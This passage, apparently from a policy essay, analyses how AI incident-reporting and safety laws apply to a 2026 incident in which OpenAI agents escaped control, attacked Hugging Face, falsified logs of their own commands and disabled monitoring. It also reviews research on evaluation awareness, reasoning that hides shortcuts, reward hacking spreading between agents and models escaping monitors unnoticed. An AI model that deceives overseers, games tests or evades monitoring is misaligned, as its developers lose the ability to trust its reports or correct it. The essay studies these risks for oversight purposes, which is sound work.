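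This last part is well drafted because, unlike the federal hacking law, it depends only on what the model did and how much harm could follow, not on what any employee intended. An unsupervised cyberattack by agents that had escaped their developer's control fits the definition.

The first three events all require actual harm, so only the fourth can alert officials before anyone is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would not have met any of the first three, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. A thief could copy a frontier model's weights and sell them abroad without triggering the first. Arnold and Llerena point out that a government would hardly need a report to learn of harm on the scale of the second.

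### Does the break-in meet the fourth test?

Arnold and Llerena applied the fourth test to the attack in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face had published only short accounts, and concluded that the attack arguably did not meet it. The long reports that OpenAI and METR published on August 26 strengthen the case that the attack met every element of the test, though more for some elements than others.

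*Deception of the developer.* In July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had only used every available means of completing their tasks. METR later found that some had falsified records of their own commands. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the scorer was OpenAI's, and an employee who tampers with a time clock deceives the employer even if no manager checks it.

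*Subverting controls or monitoring.* The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls more than once. But the law requires that they do so through deception, and bypassing a control is not the same as deceiving someone. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That comes closer to meeting the requirement, if the disclosure concerns the same agents.

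One of the four elements is that the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The attack happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking against practice targets, so Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met. It now looks like the strongest of the four, because OpenAI's August report traces the unauthorised communication between agents to training runs in May, before the evaluation began.

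*Materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy, because the damage was limited and the link to mass casualties was remote. The August reports on the attack's scale and speed, and on training's role in it, provide much better evidence of danger than anyone outside OpenAI had in July. But the agents were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored, and nobody has shown how their conduct could have led to 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The laws also set no baseline for judging whether a risk has increased.

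The case is weaker than it looks when the elements are taken separately, because the deception itself has to demonstrate the increased risk. The agents' clearest deception was a few false entries in a log, which hardly suggest a coming catastrophe. Their most dangerous conduct was the attack, in which they mostly broke through OpenAI's barriers and deceived nobody at the company. California could still argue that the deception and the attack should be considered together, because agents that learn to falsify their records are harder to stop when they attack someone, but OpenAI could reasonably dispute this. In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered the attack and that Wiener thought this was a mistake.

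| Question | Answer under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Whose interest? | The public, as possible victims of a catastrophe |
| What triggers the law? | Training a large enough model; for incident reports, a critical safety incident |
| Who bears the duty? | OpenAI, as the developer |
| Before or after harm? | Frameworks and risk summaries before; most incident reports only after |
| What must California show? | That OpenAI failed to publish or report something it had to, broke its own framework or made a misleading statement |
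| What can it order? | A court can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

### Knowing enough to report

Arnold and Llerena find the fourth test circular. Officials need reports to learn whether a model deceived its developer and whether it has become more dangerous, but a developer has to report only if both are true. The report must explain why the incident qualifies.

The July events show how long those answers can take. OpenAI says it found evidence of its agents' attack on July 20, so if the attack qualified, the company's 15-day reporting period ended on August 4. METR's finding about falsified records appeared on August 26, 37 days after OpenAI's discovery. A developer that investigated less thoroughly would have found less deception and so had less to report.

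New York and Illinois reduce this problem by starting the reporting period once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. On July 4, OpenAI's security staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. If that takeover had qualified as a critical safety incident, a 72-hour deadline would have passed around July 7, four days before the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's machines. California's 15-day deadline would have passed on July 19, after the attack was over.

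An earlier report might not have prevented the attack, because none of the three laws lets officials order a developer to stop a test. OpenAI also might not have recognised its duty to report. That duty still depends on a reasonable belief that covers both deception and catastrophic risk, and at that point the company was treating the takeover as a security problem.

New York once had a better test. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original act required a report within 72 hours of any event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. The July attack would have met that test much more easily. The March amendment replaced it with California's definition less than four months before the attack.

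### Arnold and Llerena's proposals

Arnold and Llerena would require a report when information is likely to change how officials or the public understand the risks. That would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security measures. Model theft and loss of control would be reportable even when nobody is hurt. Deception would be enough to require a report, but reports would no longer be limited to cases involving it.

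Arnold and Llerena also want reports to include more detail. The current laws require little beyond a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a report on the July attack should answer, such as how hard the isolation was to escape, what incentives the agents had, whether OpenAI had seen earlier warnings and how it planned to restart its tests safely. OpenAI and METR later answered many of these voluntarily. Another company might not, so Arnold and Llerena would give authorities the power to investigate and to write more detailed rules.

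New York may already be able to do some of this. Its act lets the new office adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, including information about what happens after an incident. The office probably could not change the definition of a critical safety incident, but it might require separate reports on escapes from test environments.

The information also has to reach people who can use it. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government but does not give the same permission for the summaries on internal use. New York's act does permit sharing those summaries. Arnold and Llerena propose sharing more with federal agencies, allied governments and sometimes companies whose software has the same weakness. This would help most when an agent has found a flaw that nobody else knows about, as OpenAI's agents did.

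### Cost, secrecy and honest testing

A wider duty would produce many more reports. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If every case required a full investigation within days, safety staff could end up writing reports to regulators instead of fixing the problem. Arnold and Llerena would keep rapid reporting for the most severe incidents, let companies describe the others in periodic reports, and accept a short notice first when a company is still trying to contain an incident. This largely answers the objection about workload, although officials would still need enough expertise to recognize a serious incident among many minor ones.

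Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a detailed report could show an attacker how to get past a developer's defences, and each additional agency with a copy could leak it. The three laws already exempt incident reports from public records requests. Arnold and Llerena want clear rules on secrecy and wider sharing, but those aims partly conflict.

The most serious objection is that a duty to report could discourage honest testing. The company that tests its models hardest will find the most alarming behaviour and have the most to report. The laws penalise a failure to report, not the incident itself, but a state could still use a report to help bring a different claim. OpenAI published a long account of the attack in August, and by mid-November nine states had sued it at least partly over rogue agents. Another company's lawyers might conclude that testing less is safer.

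Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear punishment are less willing to describe their mistakes. They propose running separate systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots and mechanics, alongside its powers to punish. The American aviation system also collects reports of near misses, events that could have gone badly wrong but didn't. The three state laws mostly leave out near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face, which harmed one company but could have been a catastrophe.

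Arnold and Llerena would let companies submit anonymous, combined reports. Anonymity works for thousands of pilots, but so few companies train frontier models that officials could often guess which one wrote a report. Their other suggestion, minimum standards for risk assessments, is more promising because a company could no longer avoid bad results by testing less. Mandatory reporting also improves on the present arrangement, in which a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent.

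OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In August the company said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This change of position makes it harder to argue that broader reporting would be too burdensome, at least for the largest developers.

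California's SB 53 omits the conditions that limit older laws, such as a sale, a misled customer or a guilty employee, but adds two of its own, mass harm and deception. Lawmakers also expected some definitions to become outdated, so the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The law does not require the department to review the definition of "critical safety incident."

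## Which alignment risks each category misses

The Hugging Face break-in had definite dates and a named victim, who noticed it. Several other risks from misaligned AI have no definite dates and no named victim to notice them. They develop gradually inside a model, a group of agents or a company, so authorities have to look for them. The seven legal categories give authorities very different reasons to look.

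| | Whose interest? | What triggers it? | Who bears the duty? | Before or after harm? | What must someone show? | What can follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | People the data describe | Processing of personal data | Whoever controls the data | Both | Mishandled personal data | Erasure, a halt, fines |
| Product safety (EU AI Act) | The public | Supply to the EU market | Developer | Both | A covered model and a breach | Restriction, recall, fines |
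| Product liability | Injured people | Injury or damage | Manufacturer | After | Defect, damage and causation | Compensation |
| Consumer protection | Consumers | Misleading or unfair conduct | Business | Both | Likely deception or unfairness | Changed practices, penalties |
| Financial stability | Users of the financial system | Weakness at a firm or key supplier | Firms and designated suppliers | Mostly before | Poor resilience | Tests, repairs, limits |
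| National security | The state | A hostile actor, dangerous capability or foreign transfer | Exporters and government suppliers | Mostly before | A threat, often in secret | Licences, exclusion |
| Catastrophic-risk statutes | Possible victims of a disaster | Training a large model | Frontier developer | Plans before, most incident reports after | A missing report or broken framework | Penalties |

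Hardly any of these triggers concern how a model behaves toward the people supervising it. The closest is in the catastrophic-risk statutes, which require a report when a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### Models that recognise tests

A safety test is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside it. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in December 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure does not measure bad behaviour, because a model that asked itself the same question during ordinary work, and behaved well in both settings, could score just as high.

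Anthropic's own measure is more closely tied to behaviour. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and a second model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published little about how those choices changed. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether the tests made the model look safer than it is.

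A model's output may not reveal that it suspects a test, either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier testing by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and European regulators later made road tests compulsory. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, which the law already banned. But nobody is known to have trained Mythos 5.2 to look for tests, so a ban on deliberate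 cheating would not help. Checking how the model behaves in real use might help, though it would require access to records that often contain customers' private data.

The EU AI Act is the law most likely to bring this problem to an authority's attention, because developers must evaluate their most capable models and the AI Office can run its own evaluations. But the results are unreliable if a model recognises that it is being tested. The state statutes are weaker here because they exclude deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. If a model behaves well because it recognises such an evaluation, its developer also has nothing to report.

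The UK AI Security Institute did notice, but it has no power to make companies submit models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

### Written reasoning that hides shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour that would be hard to see in the result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

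Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while language about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

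Suppose that the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end:

Silent shortcuts: 100 × 0.112 = 11.2 at the start, and 126 × 0.364 = 45.9 at the end

Admitted shortcuts: 100 × 0.888 = 88.8 at the start, and 126 × 0.636 = 80.1 at the end

Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, but a developer that counted only admitted shortcuts would have seen a 10% improvement. These figures come from one small training run, so they may not apply to production models.

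None of the seven categories clearly requires a developer to keep its models' reasoning informative. Google's mistake harmed nobody, and no customer used the model. Under the state statutes, a model's failure to mention a shortcut might not count as deception. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. A check before sale would therefore have missed this ability.

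The law could make this risk worse. Written reasoning is evidence, and a plaintiff suing over the July attack would certainly want the transcript in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized". A company that fears lawsuits therefore has some reason to prefer models that write less. If an authority fined developers for every shortcut recorded in their models' reasoning, the easiest way to avoid fines would be to deliberately repeat Google's mistake.

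### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the methods and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

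In Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not fully stop others from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

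Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The spread of cheating was not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

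The results still pose a problem for laws that focus on the developer. In the first round of one experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated before they had seen any teammate do so. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. A customer could easily write such a sentence. The developer could then argue that its model was safe when sold, and the customer could answer that it had explicitly forbidden cheating.

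Incident rules can have the same weakness. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents involving high-risk AI for assuming that one system causes one incident. It gives the example of pricing programs in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another until prices rose without any agreement to raise them.

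Financial supervisors are the most likely to notice this kind of problem, because part of their job is to study what many firms do at once. But they would look at banks and trading firms, not a software company with 256 coding agents. Vaid suggests testing models while they can see other agents' graded work. The AI Office could ask for such tests under the AI Act's evaluation duty, although that duty does not specifically mention groups of agents.

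### Unreleased models that build their successors

If an internal model with a hidden fault helps build its successor, it could pass the fault on before anyone outside the company has seen either model.

The most detailed outside evidence on this practice is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that scores on a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

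Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. The study measured speed and did not show that any model had passed a fault to its successor, but faster development leaves people less time to find such a fault.

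Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions make it very hard for outsiders to check the conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an earlier Anthropic report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. A state would struggle to prove that the public statement was false, although "about two" would have been more informative.

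METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also concluded that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its recent changes.

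The state statutes are the most likely to bring this risk to an authority's attention before it causes harm, because they require large developers to send officials regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. However, METR's specialists spent eleven weeks inside the company and remained very uncertain, so an emergency services office is unlikely to learn more from a short summary. The AI Act might also apply if it covers models in internal use, which is disputed.

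### Human oversight that weakens slowly

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The institute based that work partly on interviews with 25 experts, so it is mainly informed judgment about what could go wrong. The institute now also has measurements from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which tracked several properties that monitoring depends on and found that many are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

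One of the institute's experiments gave models a chance to escape a simulated isolated environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Ifeng reports that in the least protected environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The institute tested a version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Even so, the institute saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

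In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a similar decline can go unchallenged in an organisation. Seals on the space shuttle's rocket boosters had come back damaged from several flights. Engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, but they became more willing to accept the damage each time the shuttle landed safely. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven people died.

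An AI company's monitor could catch 95% of dangerous actions one year, 90% the next and 80% the year after without triggering a reporting deadline or giving any customer a legal claim. The summaries that developers send to California could reveal the trend only if they contained the same measurements each time, which the law does not require. Central banks handle slow change better. The Bank of England publishes its view of financial risks twice a year whether or not anything has gone wrong, but no authority has a comparable duty to report on AI oversight.

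### What the law is waiting for

Most of these gaps arise because a law depends on a sale, a victim, a human wrongdoer, a broken promise or a single event. The table gives a rough judgment of how often each condition is met before serious harm occurs.

| | A sale | A victim | A human wrongdoer | A broken promise | A single event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that recognise tests | Usually | No | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
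| Reasoning that hides shortcuts | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
| Cheating that spreads | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
| Models that build successors | No | No | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
| Oversight that weakens | Usually | No | Rarely | Sometimes | No |

The AI Act's rules for models apply only if a model is sold or otherwise supplied. Product liability requires a victim, hacking law requires a guilty person, deception claims require a broken promise, and incident reporting requires an event.

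Much of the legal debate since July has concerned unreleased models. Applying the AI Act to all of them would clearly help with models that build their successors, which may be the most important of the five risks because one fault could affect every later model. But the other four risks also occur in products already on sale. For those risks, the more common obstacle is that no single event requires anyone to report.

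One solution is to copy air pollution law. Under the US Clean Air Act, states measure the air continuously, without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Developers could report a few fixed measurements every three months, such as how often a model acts on a suspicion that it is in a test, how often it hides a shortcut and how often it escapes a standard monitor. If a bad number led straight to a fine, developers would train their models to improve the number, and Google's experience suggests that the underlying behaviour could get worse. It would be safer to treat a bad number as a reason for closer inspection.

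### Stretching existing law

Authorities can start by applying existing laws more broadly. The AI Office could state in guidelines that a proper evaluation tests groups of agents and checks whether the model recognised the test. An attorney general could argue that a company misleads customers if it advertises good safety results while knowing that its model behaved differently in the tests than in real work. Neither step needs a new statute, so both could happen within months.

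A broad reading of existing law can fail in court years later, and a deception claim based on test results would give companies another reason to publish less. No existing duty comes close to covering a slow decline in oversight, so there is very little law to interpret broadly for that risk.

### Coordinating authorities

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued that overlapping authority is normal in American government and often impossible to remove. They preferred to manage it through duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies, joint rules and direction from the White House. In one of their examples, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates greenhouse gases from cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates fuel economy. Because burning less fuel also produces less carbon dioxide,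 the two agencies wrote their standards together in 2010, which let carmakers plan for one consistent set of requirements.

AI authorities could do something similar with evidence. For example, California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office could use a single incident form, and each could add questions for its own law. Britain's data protection, competition, communications and financial regulators already work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, though the AI Security Institute is not a member.

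Coordination is harder here than it was for the agencies Freeman and Rossi studied. Those agencies shared a president and a Congress, while the authorities interested in the July attack answer to several states, the federal government and the EU. Coordination also cannot create a power that none of the authorities has. If each can act only after an incident, working together gives them no basis for asking about a monitor that gets slightly worse each month.

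### A single agency

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

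The case for a department holds with or without the ban. A permanent body with its own specialists could follow all five risks at once and see connections between them. For example, it might notice that a model that recognises tests is also helping to build its successor, which means the successor's developers are relying on doubtful results. A pause would go further by stopping work on the successor, but models already in use would still recognise tests and learn from one another's cheating.

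The main objection to a single AI department is that no other regulator might catch what it misses. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and its critics had to take their case elsewhere. Congress split it up in 1974 because the two roles conflicted. An AI department could face a similar conflict, since governments want a strong AI industry as well as a safe one. If it replaced state regulators and other agencies, anyone who thought it too lenient would have fewer authorities to turn to. A department that added to existing authorities would avoid much of that danger.

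### Does overlap make anyone safer?

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He compared it to spare parts, which keep a machine working when one part fails. If five authorities each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a danger, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, compared with 70% for one authority.

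The benefit mostly disappears if the authorities share a blind spot. Suppose that half of all dangers involve no sale, victim or event, so nobody notices them, and that each authority notices 60% of the rest. Each still notices 30% overall, but the chance that all five miss a danger is now:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 51%

Overlap can also make each authority less careful. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards may each rely on the others. If our five authorities relaxed until each had a 5% chance of noticing the danger, all five would miss it 77% of the time (0.95⁵), more often than one attentive authority would.

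The July attack partly supports both views. After it became public, the overlapping laws worked fairly well. The AI Office could demand documents from OpenAI, and California could sue over the company's safety promises without settling whether EU law covered an unreleased model. But no authority acted on the warning signs inside OpenAI between May and early July, and the later responses relied heavily on what companies chose to disclose. Officials have also pointed to other laws. For example, the EU's technology commissioner answered concerns about liability by citing the AI Act.

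American transport law has a rule that stops an agency from quietly leaving a problem to someone else. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order changes. But when it sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule could apply to the British and American testing institutes. If one of them found that in 96% of runs a model considered whether it was being tested, a named authority would have to respond publicly, even if nobody had yet been harmed.
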